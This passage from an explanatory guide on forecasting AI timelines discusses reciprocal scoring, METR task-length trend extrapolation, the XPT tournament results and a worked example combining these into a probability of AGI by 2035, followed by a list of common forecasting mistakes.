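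Private knowledge is another problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing by using it if the other group hasn't read it. Large teams that share information reduce this risk. If each of a team's 50 members has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 per cent.

A shared bias is harder to fix. Karger and colleagues argue that nobody should expect forecasters with strong records to be biased. But superforecasters with excellent records on geopolitics underestimated how fast AI would progress. If forecasters had been scored on how well they predicted each other's answers, someone who privately gave AI a 30 per cent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and knew the others would say about 2 per cent, would have done best to say 2 per cent.

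The XPT used reciprocal scoring on its long-range questions. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38 per cent, while that of domain experts grew by 35 per cent. The superforecasters may have learned from one another or become better at guessing what the others would say. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still think the method is worthwhile, but acknowledge that the gains in information may be modest and limited to one to five years ahead. Until outcomes are known, readers can treat reciprocal scoring as a sign of effort but not as a track record.

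### Compare the result with a trend line

A trend can show whether a survey assumes that progress will speed up or slow down. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts expected METR's measure of task length to double about every seven months for the rest of the year, reaching 3.4 hours. Their date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks then implies only one doubling in just over three years. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or many of them answered each question without looking at the other. (The two medians may also belong to different people.)

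The longest task AI could complete on METR's measure was 3.1 hours in May 2026. A working year, about 2,000 hours, is 9.3 doublings away. AI would reach that length in mid-2029 if it doubles every four months, in the second half of 2030 if every five and a half months, and in 2035 if every twelve months. These dates are for software tasks, and someone still has to judge how long AI would then need to reach the standard in every other profession.

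Extrapolation works best when the trend directly measures what is being forecast. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues give an example in *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Simon and Newell, without such a chart, had put the date almost thirty years too early. Human players and chess programs are rated on the same scale, but AGI has no equivalent.

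Another approach is to ask forecasters for a model's inputs rather than its conclusion. When asked directly, the XPT's superforecasters gave a 3.8 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* put their forecasts of inputs such as computing costs into Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates when enough computing power to train such an AI will be attainable, and got about 35 per cent by 2070. Some of the gap comes from definitions. The direct question required world output to exceed its previous peak by 15 per cent in a year, while the model covers only computing power and uses Cotra's own estimate of how much is needed. Even so, a ninefold difference is a reason to give the direct answer less weight.

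### A worked case

Suppose a reader in late 2026 needs the chance that AGI, as LEAP defines it, will arrive by 2035. The experts gave 25 per cent by 2039, so a straight line from zero in 2026 gives about 17 per cent by 2035. They also gave a probability of 0.8 that AGI arrives before 2100, and multiplying by that lowers the forecast to about 14 per cent.

The published figures are already medians. The superforecasters' date is only three years earlier, so the reader doesn't change the weights. She doesn't extremize, because the panel may share a bias and its members see much of the same evidence.

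To adjust for past errors, she uses three multipliers. With a multiplier of 0.38, nine years of real time cover what the panel expected to take 24, so she uses the panel's chance by 2050 as the chance by 2035 and multiplies it by 0.8, which gives 40 per cent. With a multiplier of 1.5, nine years cover only what the panel expected to take six, and the chance is 9 per cent.

| Multiplier | AGI by 2035 | Weight |
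|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 14% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 20% |
| Weighted average | 21% | |

The weights are her judgement. She gives the early arrival of AI in mathematics and software more weight than the slow year of 2025, but leaves half on no correction. The even-odds date moves only from the late 2050s to about 2052, while the chance by 2035 rises by half. (She keeps the 80 per cent fixed, which slightly understates the effect of the low multiplier.)

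For the trend, she gives a 70 per cent chance that AI will complete year-long software tasks by 2033. If it does, she gives a 50 per cent chance that it will meet LEAP's standard across the other professions by 2035. She ignores other routes to that standard, so she multiplies the two chances to get 35 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds for 21 and 35 per cent gives a combined forecast of 27 per cent.

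She then checks how much the forecast depends on her choices. It falls to 17 per cent if she uses only the multiplier of 1 and cuts the trend estimate to 20 per cent, and rises to 45 per cent if she uses only 0.38 and raises the trend estimate to 50 per cent. She can fairly state her forecast as about 27 per cent, and plausibly anywhere from 17 to 45. The panel answered before METR's November estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. If she accepts that estimate, she might change the weights to 50, 40 and 10 per cent, which would raise the survey's part of the forecast from 21 per cent to about 26.

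Finally, she writes down what would make her redo the forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, or that substantially automates more than half of AI research. They recommend planning for a range of outcomes instead of a single date. With a 27 per cent chance of AGI by 2035, her plans should work whether or not it arrives by then.

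### Common mistakes

- Taking the multiplier from one famous success. Olympiad gold is the natural example because it came early.
- Correcting the same error twice. A reader who picks the most bullish group because forecasters used to be too slow, and then applies a multiplier for the same reason, has done this.
- Treating a survey and a trend as independent evidence. LEAP's experts saw METR's figures before they answered, so agreement between their forecast and the trend adds less than it seems to.
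- Extremizing a low probability because the method worked in geopolitics. The lower the forecast, the more it costs to be wrong.
- Moving the median and forgetting the rest of the distribution. The chance of arrival in the next ten years often matters more to a decision than the even-odds date, and it can change by half while that date barely moves.
- Reporting the final figure without the choices behind it. Someone who disagrees with one weight should be able to change it and get a new answer.
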